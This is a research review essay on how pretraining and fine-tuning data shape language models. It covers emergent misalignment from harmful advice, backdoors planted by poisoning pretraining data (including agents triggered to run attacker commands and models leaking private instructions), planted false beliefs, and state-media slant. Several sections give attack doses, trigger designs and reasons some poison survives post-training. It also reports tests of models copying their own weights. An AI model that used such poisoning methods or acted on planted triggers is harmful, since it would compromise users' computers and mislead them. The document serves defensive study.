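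Other small datasets affect behaviour unrelated to their subject. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, models trained on insecure code expressed a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues produced it with 18,447 short conversations containing risky advice on money, medicine and extreme sports. In one example of such advice, from their midtraining documents, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights, and the assistant recommends rest and ibuprofen.

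The tests for broader effects included questions about the model's goals, requests for forbidden help, an offer to let the model copy its own weights elsewhere if it ran a malicious database command, and an open-ended version of the questions from Tice and colleagues. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the model midtrained on quarantine documents misbehaved about 2% of the time on these tests. After that fine-tuning, the model without those documents misbehaved 41% of the time, even though the harmful set was less than a tenth the size of the 200,000 ordinary conversations both models had already been trained on.

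RL had an even stronger effect. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded dangerous answers to about 15,400 questions of the same kind, misbehaviour rose almost to the maximum on both those questions and the broader tests.

The results of the ship and advice experiments are consistent if the effect of fine-tuning depends on how much the examples reveal about the assistant's character. An assistant with almost any personality might choose a cheaper crew, but few would tell someone with symptoms of a heart attack to take ibuprofen, so training a model to imitate that answer may give it a worse character everywhere. If so, a small correction can also generalize if it shows why the assistant acts as it does. Kutasov and colleagues' result supports this, since training on their 3 million tokens of careful ethical advice reduced Claude's misconduct in situations that looked quite different from the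 training examples.

The quarantine documents prevented some of the damage, but a method that needed less compute worked at least as well after SFT. Instead of midtraining on 300 million tokens, O'Brien and colleagues stated in the prompt during fine-tuning that the assistant deliberately gives harmful advice. The prompt accounted for the advice, which made the advice weaker evidence of the model's normal character. When tested without the prompt, the model gave less harmful advice than it did with the document method, and it misbehaved about as much on the broader tests. The documents did better in one of the RL experiments, where the best set kept misbehaviour low in every run and the prompt failed in at least one.

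The protection from the documents was also fragile. Telling the finished model that it was in "quarantine mode", using that ordinary term instead of the invented one, raised misbehaviour on the broader tests from 17% to 37%. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" raised it less. The same method did little for a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results for a 550-billion-parameter one. In the 120-billion-parameter model, increasing the documents from 300 million tokens to 1.8 billion made the results worse. The researchers suggest that after so many examples of AIs misbehaving, the model may retain the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

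### From trading ships to planted text

Fine-tuning on 164 examples might not override text planted on the real web. The charter exists only in the researchers' documents, so nothing else in pretraining supports it, whereas decades of fiction would support a planted claim that AIs protect themselves from shutdown. Baines and colleagues also set the prices so that control models would choose fairly evenly between the two rules, which helps detect a weak effect but also makes the effect easier to reverse.

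The examples also had an advantage in timing, because they came immediately before the test, after the documents had been added late, in midtraining. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of positive documents lasted best when the documents were spread throughout training. Nobody has tried the 164 examples on a model seeded that way, or checked whether the examples' effect would survive further training on other subjects.

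Charter-following collapsed at several doses in all three models that had responded to the charter documents, so the collapse is unlikely to be an accident. The exact percentages are less reliable because most conditions had only one training run.

The most important difference is that the researchers knew what they were correcting. They wrote both rules, then used a program to find cases where the two conflict. A developer who doesn't know that somebody has planted a motive couldn't write such a program. The 164 examples also came from the same generator as the tests, although the tests used different wording.

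Another experiment by Baines and colleagues used real examples of good conduct instead of an invented charter. Following Li and colleagues, they trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant acting on its principles, with or without first training it on documents explaining those principles. They then replaced some of the answers with ones that violated the principles and tested the model for misconduct when acting as an agent.

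| Answers replaced | Misconduct with documents | Misconduct without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents' advantage fell only from 38 points to 34, so their effect lasted far better here than in the charter experiment. One reason may be that the other 98% of the examples still showed good conduct, whereas most of the ship examples favoured neither rule. Yet about 200 bad answers made a well-seeded model misbehave five times as often. When a fifth of the answers were bad, the seeded model misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as a model that had only ordinary instruction training.

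Qwen3, a newer model of the same size, was less sensitive. It returned to its original rate of misconduct only when 80% of the answers were bad. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter response in Qwen2.5 too, but their curve started at about 50% misconduct with no bad answers. Another of their charts gave 5% for the same condition, and Baines and colleagues measured 3% when they tested the published model.

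A developer could easily introduce errors on this scale by accident. For example, if a grading program consistently gives higher scores to answers that sound confident, 2% of the training examples might reward an assistant for hiding uncertainty. Random mistakes would probably do less harm, since they wouldn't all push the model in the same direction. The experiments suggest that a developer who relies on seeded documents for good behaviour should look for systematic errors in the post-training data before adding more documents. In the charter experiment, increasing the documents from 190 million tokens to a billion had far less effect than removing 164 bad examples would have had.

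## Poisoned pretraining data that survives safety training

Baines and colleagues could weaken a seeded motive with 164 examples because those examples posed the same kind of problem as the tests. A developer has no such examples for a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains its trigger. Security researchers call harmful planted training data "poison", and since 2024 several teams have poisoned pretraining data to find out whether a backdoor survives post-training.

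### Why a trigger changes the question

A model with a backdoor responds to prompts without the trigger just as a normal model would, so post-training on those prompts has no error to correct. If training followed the persona selection model's formula exactly, no amount of ordinary post-training would remove the backdoor. In the same way, examples of candid conversation don't make it less likely that an assistant hides its mistakes only on a company's servers.

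In practice, a backdoor can weaken in two ways even if the trigger never appears during training. The same weights produce both the triggered and the ordinary behaviour, so changes made for other reasons can damage the backdoor. Training can also generalise, so a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may still refuse them when the trigger is present.

Testing, like training, is likely to miss rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a developer who checks 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

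The best-known experiment on this subject is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), Hubinger and colleagues gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of backdoor, and both survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. SFT on good responses was the most effective countermeasure, especially for small models.

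But Hubinger and colleagues inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning, after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that this took a large amount of malicious data and doubt that an attacker would realistically have access at that stage. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but it doesn't show whether someone who can only publish web pages could create one.

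### Four attacks using 0.1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poison scattered at random. They then applied SFT on helpful conversations and on safe responses to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same data. They tested each of four attacks in separate models.

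| Attack | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model produces gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Model repeats its private instructions | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
| Model complies with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe responses |
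| Model favours one side of a comparison | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training. By that loose standard, every attack except jailbreaking persisted. They didn't measure most of the attacks numerically before post-training, because base models can't hold the conversations that the tests require. Without those measurements, there is no way to calculate how much of those attacks' effect survived.

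The gibberish attack was the strongest. It worked about as well with a tenth of the poison, and it still clearly persisted when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as the unpoisoned ones. Nothing in the post-training data resembled a user receiving gibberish, so neither accidental damage nor generalisation seems to have weakened the attack much.

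Jailbreaking is the exception one would expect if training against a behaviour generalises to prompts with the trigger. The safety data paired harmful requests with safe responses, so even without the trigger, it trained the model to make the decision that the attack was supposed to reverse. But the poisoned models may also have been too weak to write a usable harmful answer. They were trained on about 5% as much data as the fully trained OLMo models that they copied, and when the trigger was present, they often produced incoherent text, some of it with hints of unsafe content. The trigger therefore still affected the models, but either safety training or their limited ability kept the effect from being dangerous.

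The comparison attack is the most relevant to seeding, because it has no trigger and would affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as the heights of two mountains. They planted a randomly chosen favourite for each product pair and the wrong answer for each factual pair. They wrote 50 questions per pair, using 40 in the poisoned data and keeping 10 for testing. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer for more pairs in both categories than the unpoisoned models did. In one response, the 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas is smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

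Any question about the two products during post-training would have brought out the planted claim, but presumably none was asked. Implanted facts therefore raise much the same problem as backdoors, because post-training provides no signal against a planted claim if its subject never comes up, or against a backdoor if its trigger never appears.

The test measured only which of two prepared answers the model found more probable, so a slight change in probability could flip a nearly balanced pair. It didn't measure whether the model would bring up the claim itself, reason from it or act on it. The poison was also very repetitive. With 100 million tokens spread over 4,000 questions, each short exchange must have appeared many times, and deduplication as thorough as Olmo 3's might have removed most of the copies.

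Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could plant 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for it to enter training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus, so those edits would reach roughly 0.27% of it. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, so the same edits would reach less than 0.003%. But the Olmo 3 mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, so the edits would still cover more than 150 million, which exceeds all the poison in any of Zhang and colleagues' models. Whether the larger corpus is safer depends on whether a backdoor needs a certain share of the training data or a fixed amount.

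### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues found that the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, at least when its goal is to make the model output gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more data, as developers do. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed on every model with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack was about equally effective in both.

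If this holds for commercial models, larger training corpora don't protect against poisoning and only make the poison harder to find. But Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish in base models, and they say they have not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that an attacker would still have to design poison that resists post-training.

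An appendix to the same paper does test a kind of post-training, on a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers treated answering in German as a stand-in for malicious behaviour, then fine-tuned the poisoned models on what they call simulated alignment data, which pairs German questions with English answers.

Souly and colleagues describe those examples as German questions answered in English and mention no trigger in them. So the examples trained the model against the behaviour itself, in the situation where it would most naturally occur, and the correction carried over to prompts with the trigger. A developer could therefore weaken a backdoor like this one without finding the trigger, but would need to know, or guess, what it makes the model do. If the questions had contained the trigger, the experiment would show only that a developer can train away a backdoor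 after finding its trigger.

Just 50 to 100 such examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and with 100 the attack success rate was below 30%. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had poisoned by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples, 90 or 180 of which contained the trigger. The result therefore shows that a small amount of data can correct a recently fine-tuned model, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate of how much data is needed to remove poison introduced in pretraining.

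To test poison in pretraining data, Souly and colleagues used published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to resume its pretraining partway through with poison added. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on 2,000 of the German questions brought the attack success rate close to zero, with or without a round of general instruction training beforehand. This is the best evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can defeat a pretraining backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

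But the correction was crude, because it taught the model to answer German speakers in English, which most of them wouldn't want. This didn't matter in the experiment, where German only stood in for something harmful, but it would for a behaviour that is usually legitimate and harmful only in the wrong circumstances, such as recommending a repair shop or running a command on a computer. A developer can't train a model never to do those things, so they need examples that distinguish the harmful cases from the legitimate ones.

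There is also evidence that unrelated training can damage a backdoor by accident. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly faded. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then continued training it on harmless, unrelated examples. After about 100,000 of those, the attack success rate was close to zero. The persona selection model's formula would predict no decline, so the weights shared between the backdoor and ordinary behaviour evidently matter. But 100,000 unrelated examples is a lot compared with 100 that target the behaviour, even allowing for the different models and backdoors.

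*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Poisoning 2% of the SFT examples gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After DPO on clean pairs, a separate scoring model rated responses with and without the trigger about the same, which suggests that the backdoor no longer worked. But both this backdoor and the Llama one were added during fine-tuning, just before the training that weakened them. Documents spread through a whole pretraining run could have a more durable effect, as Tice and colleagues found for positive portrayals of AI.

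### Backdoors in agents that run commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far, following a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. (This is a different team from the one that trained Claude models on documents about reward hacking.) The backdoor made the agent issue a command that could give the attacker control of the user's computer, whereas earlier backdoors in pretraining data only changed what a chatbot wrote.

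The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through clean post-training modelled on Olmo 3's. SFT used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them on command-line work and roughly a tenth from a safety dataset. DPO used 9,369 pairs about safety, and RL rewarded correct solutions to 200 command-line tasks.

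They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to show the agent, for instance on a page it reads. The other was ordinary-looking text that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would need to do nothing further once the model was deployed. The test prompts for the ordinary-looking trigger used variants that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

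The first number in each table cell is the percentage of prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The second is the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded. Both are averages over three training runs.

| Model and trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ordinary | 14.2 / 0.7 | 15.4 / 0.8 | 13.1 / 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 55.9 / 14.1 | 56.0 / 13.6 | 51.9 / 10.9 |
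| 4 billion, ordinary | 92.0 / 48.7 | 91.3 / 48.3 | 92.7 / 50.9 |
| 4 billion, rare | 13.1 / 2.2 | 13.8 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 1.8 |

The paper's headline figure of roughly 92% is a success rate over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this measure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The measure is reasonable for judging the danger but poor for judging how much post-training overrides, because the 32-attempt rate might hardly have changed even if post-training had halved the single-attempt rate from 50% to 25%. The single-attempt rate didn't fall either. At 4 billion parameters, requests containing the ordinary trigger produced the attacker's command on the first try about half the time, and DPO and RL didn't change that.

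Success was also concentrated on certain prompts. In one run with the rare trigger, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded after RL. If every prompt were equally susceptible, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{32} \approx 73\%$$

The measured figure was 20%, so the agent was fairly likely to issue the command on a minority of prompts and almost never did so on the rest. A tester who knew the trigger could still miss the backdoor through an unlucky choice of prompts.

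Retention makes little sense as a measure here. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command in only 3.8% of single attempts with the ordinary trigger, so its later rate of 50.9% would mean a retention of over 1,300%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the base model's not having learned the conversation format used in the tests. SFT taught it to answer requests with commands, which made the seeded behaviour possible. A developer who tested only the base model would have seen much less of that behaviour.

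The controls are convincing. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on modified versions of the rare-trigger prompts. Their scores on general and command-line benchmarks matched those of the clean models, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

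Hu and colleagues also compared poison that demonstrates the behaviour in imitation conversations with poison that states the association as a fact in ordinary prose. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, the demonstrations succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts after RL, and the statements in 50.9%. They suggest that clean conversations can overwrite the habit of responding that demonstrations teach, but never contradict the statements, which teach something closer to a belief. This would fit the results on comparisons between products, but they didn't test the explanation directly, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways. Statements aren't always more effective, since Baines and colleagues found in their experiments with ships that documents with worked examples did better than documents that only described the rules.

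The attack became much weaker with less poison. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.01% reduced success after RL from 4.0% of single attempts to 0.04%. At 0.0005% (2,500 documents), the rate was 0.07%. Hu and colleagues emphasise that this is above zero, and the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts, on average, for each success.

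They also tried 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish, in five combinations of model and trigger. The agents never issued the command after any stage of post-training, so the 250 figure doesn't carry over to a more complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training. It isn't clear that any fixed number works across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter one, which was trained on two and a half times as much text in total. Dilution may have mattered after all, or the difference may be noise, since each result comes from a single run.

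### From small agents to commercial models

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it past the crawler and the filters first. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines that step and concludes that public comment sections and similar interfaces are a feasible route. It also stresses the need to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and curation, which most earlier work ignored. A backdoor that needs half a million documents, as the full dose in the agent experiment did, is far more exposed to filtering than one that needs 250.

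Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate rose with size in every comparison at the full dose. The trend for the ordinary trigger is steep, but it rests on three sizes, and the largest is far smaller than commercial models. Results also varied widely between runs, with single-attempt success after RL ranging from 1.5% to 25.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for the attack that leaks private instructions. A more capable model might learn the association better, or it might recognise the command as dangerous and decline to run it. The largest agent in the experiment was unlikely to recognise the danger, since it produced exactly the reference command for only about 12% of ordinary requests.

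The post-training used much less data than Olmo 3's, with 200 RL tasks compared with about 105,000 prompts. For the largest model, it took about 5.5% of the GPU time, a larger share than DeepSeek-V3's 0.2% but smaller than Olmo 3's. The RL penalized drift from the starting model, which may have protected the backdoor. Unrelated training eventually weakened the backdoor in Llama, so a full commercial pipeline might weaken this one more. There was also no midtraining, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how including it would affect the poison.

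A naturally occurring trigger may also appear in the developer's training data with normal responses, and training on those examples would weaken the backdoor. This is very unlikely to happen with a rare string, but the rare string was also much less effective as a trigger.

The biggest gap is that nobody tried to remove the backdoor. The post-training data included safe responses to harmful conversations but, as far as the description shows, no examples that teach an agent to be cautious before running a suspicious command. The German experiment suggests adding a few thousand such examples, without the trigger, and testing whether the agent's caution carries over to cases where the trigger is present. The developer wouldn't have to know the trigger, but would have to anticipate that kind of misbehaviour or pay for an audit that looks for hidden behaviour. Until someone runs this test, the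 results only show what happens when a developer suspects nothing.

Hu and colleagues put more trust in checks applied when the agent is used, such as confining it to a restricted environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks work whether or not post-training has removed the backdoor, because the agent has to issue a command before it can do any harm. They offer less protection against a chatbot that subtly favors one brand of printer, since its answer looks like any other recommendation.

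## Facts, opinions and values that post-training seldom addresses

Post-training leaves most claims alone. Developers train assistants to answer politely, refuse dangerous requests and get maths and code right, and few of their examples concern the date of a treaty, the lifespan of a printer or the way a government treats its critics. A claim left alone in this way can make a chatbot quietly favour one brand of printer without any trigger. If an SFT example happens to repeat a false claim, training reinforces it. Preference training and RL hardly changed Olmo 3's general knowledge score, and if they leave true facts in place, there is little reason to expect them to remove only the false ones.

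A model could still stop asserting a seeded claim that nobody has corrected. The rest of the corpus may contradict the claim, so that the model rejects it when reasoning about it. Training on other subjects may erode it, as happened with one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. Or post-training may teach a general habit, such as staying neutral about politics, that also covers the claim. How much protection these effects give depends on the kind of claim.

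### False facts in a finished assistant

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been post-trained. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, totalling about 20 million tokens. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually planting one claim at a time.

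One planted claim was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether the model would apply it in distant contexts, the researchers asked for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget (hotter ovens wear out sooner). They also challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having Claude argue against the claim over four turns. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to check whether the claim looked like a true statement or a false one.

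| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected |
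| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, classed most of the planted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. The strict probe in the table came from a harder test on a smaller model, in which the researchers looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements, including true statements planted in the same way. When this probe detects a planted falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The probe may have detected a quirk of the synthetic documents, which use more words expressing surprise than normal web text does.

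Belief could also vary with the task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and found that making it think for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, did almost nothing to help it catch such errors. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes and then settled on 450°F anyway. These models are weaker than current ones, so the result may not carry over, but the researchers also found that planted beliefs were as strong or stronger in larger models.

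The trained model wasn't just pretending. When the researchers instead prompted an untrained copy to pretend that a claim was true, it answered direct questions accordingly but largely dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning.

### What makes planted documents convincing

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models, like human readers, discount claims from untrusted sources. They rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in how much the models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

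Consistency mattered much more. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders for names. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly both produced large improvements, but making the documents look more realistic did little. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying it to related subjects.

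This favours anyone who can publish many different pages with the same message, even under unknown names. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating all 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. Five million tokens would be less than 0.0001% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

But those documents made up half of a short training run, with no further training afterward. Nobody has shown that the same number would work when scattered among trillions of tokens. Because the experiment trained an already finished assistant, it shows that such an assistant has little general resistance to a plausible falsehood, but not that the falsehood would survive two million SFT examples. The closest evidence on survival comes from Zhang and colleagues, who planted comparisons between products and between facts in pretraining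 data and found that they still affected answers after SFT and DPO.

Post-training probably contributes little even to a model's resistance to obvious falsehoods. A model has read thousands of texts that use the correct law of gravity, and Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim beforehand was a good predictor of how well the claim would take hold. A model would show almost no such resistance to a false opening year for a small town's railway station.

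### State media in training corpora

Governments already publish political claims on the scale that seeding requires, whether or not they have AI in mind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced some of this text into CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Then they searched the Chinese part of the corpus for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

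About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The researchers point out that there were 41 times as many matching pages as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's website. There were 12 times as many matching pages as pages they found with text copied from Wikipedia, which is the fairer comparison.

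Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of the text. Copying probably also explains why *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure for Chinese. It searched the FineWeb corpora only for pages hosted by state media outlets themselves, which made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages.

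The same count reached 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur, though some of those pages came from editorially independent outlets. In English, state media fell to 0.19% of pages by 2025, but the proportion of those pages from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% (or from 33% to 82% with an older classification of the outlets). Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking web crawlers, which keeps their work out of training data and leaves a larger share to outlets that want to be included.

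To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same instruction training in English. Finally, they asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics and compared the answers with those of a model that had only the instruction training.

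All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. After 64,000, it said China was a democracy and not an autocracy, while the model trained on other web pages still called it autocratic. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with simplified Chinese, but answers in English changed too.

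So the slant survived instruction training, although this was a weak test. The model saw the articles right before instruction training, and English instructions on general subjects were unlikely to change what it wrote in Chinese about the Communist Party. The researchers also didn't measure the slant before instruction training, so it is impossible to calculate how much of it survived.

### The same pattern in commercial assistants

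Commercial assistants get far more post-training. Waight and colleagues couldn't remove state media from such a model's training data, so they compared its answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, expecting Chinese text in the corpus to influence the Chinese answers more. Nine research assistants judged pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. The research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

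With a language model as the judge, the figures for China were 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for the more capable GPT-4o. The larger of two Claude models also had the bigger gap. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language, answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

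Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026. Every model still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models were also much better than the older ones at completing distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, which suggests that their training data included state media too.

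None of this proves that state media caused the gap. Chinese text written without state involvement may also be more favourable to China than English text, and in the Llama experiment ordinary Chinese pages raised favourability. A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese is a less likely explanation, because questions about Britain and the United States showed no such gap. Developers may also do less post-training in languages other than English, which would leave the pretraining text with more influence on the answers. Even then, commercial post-training would not have overridden what the models learned about these governments from text in those languages.

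Waight and colleagues note that a developer could close the gap by fine-tuning extensively or by silently translating questions into English. The second method would give all users the slant of the English corpus.

### Opinions that SFT sets

Assistants do get plenty of training on well-known controversies, even when nobody intends to give them political views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how this training changes the positions models express. They tested four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 550 questions about 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and repeated the questions throughout post-training. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral.

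The researchers trained copies of each base model on one of two popular SFT datasets, neither designed to teach political views. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its examples on these topics are neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its examples on these topics express support. The trained models largely adopted the stance most common in their dataset. WildChat raised the smallest model's rate of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed that rate but raised the rate of supportive responses by 15 points.

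For questions like these, ordinary post-training can quickly replace the base model's usual answer. This makes the choice of SFT data a political decision, even if the developer doesn't see it as one.

Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although their results include increases of 20 and 27 points in support for climate action under two of the three methods. In most of the datasets' response pairs, both responses expressed much the same position and differed mainly in style. When they made 9,453 pairs with opposite positions, DPO strongly reinforced the preferred position if the model already leaned that way, but only partly reversed the model's position if it leaned the other way. PPO, an RL method that penalises drift from the starting model, hardly changed anything until the researchers reduced the penalty.

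Older work also suggests that both pretraining and post-training shape a model's positions. According to Li and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that models pick up political bias from pretraining corpora and carry it into tasks such as detecting hate speech. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a small amount of slanted instruction data can shift a model's positions, even on topics the data doesn't cover. The first result is now mostly of historical interest, since models and post-training have changed so much since 2023.

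Bhatia and colleagues deliberately did not study the role of pretraining, so they didn't test whether SFT on WildChat would make two copies of a base model converge after being seeded with opposite opinions. That experiment would settle how far SFT overrides a seeded opinion. Their results suggest that the two models' direct answers would become more alike. But an assistant that declines to take sides on immigration may still lean one way when it drafts a housing policy or summarises a report. What a model says about a principle can differ from what it does. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the shipping clerks could still state the charter's rules after they had mostly stopped following them.

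The state media results are consistent with these results if what matters is how well SFT data covers a topic in a given language. SFT data contains many answers about immigration, mostly in English and many of them cautious. It presumably contains far fewer answers in Belarusian about the government of Belarus.

### Compassion for animals

If a seeded value lasts when post-training doesn't address it, compassion for animals should last, since ordinary post-training ignores it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study it partly for this reason in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that associate AI assistants with concern for animals and present this concern as part of competent decision-making. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate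 answers. They then gave both copies further instruction training on unrelated subjects.

The researchers used 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management. A language model scored each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and whether it brought up large-scale harm to them unprompted. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

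| Stage | Documents | Questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The documents' advantage was gone after 5,000 fine-tuning examples, none of which were meant to affect the model's views on animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh see this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning leaves intact whatever it doesn't contradict.

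The loss of compassion may be smaller than it looks. Both models had trained on pro-animal text, so neither is a proper control, and we can't tell from the table how much of the seeding was left. The second model's score also rose by 11 points during training that had nothing to do with animals. Some of the score must therefore reflect how a model writes its answers, since a longer answer that weighs several considerations can meet more of the criteria. Training on short, simple answers could lower the score without making the model less compassionate.

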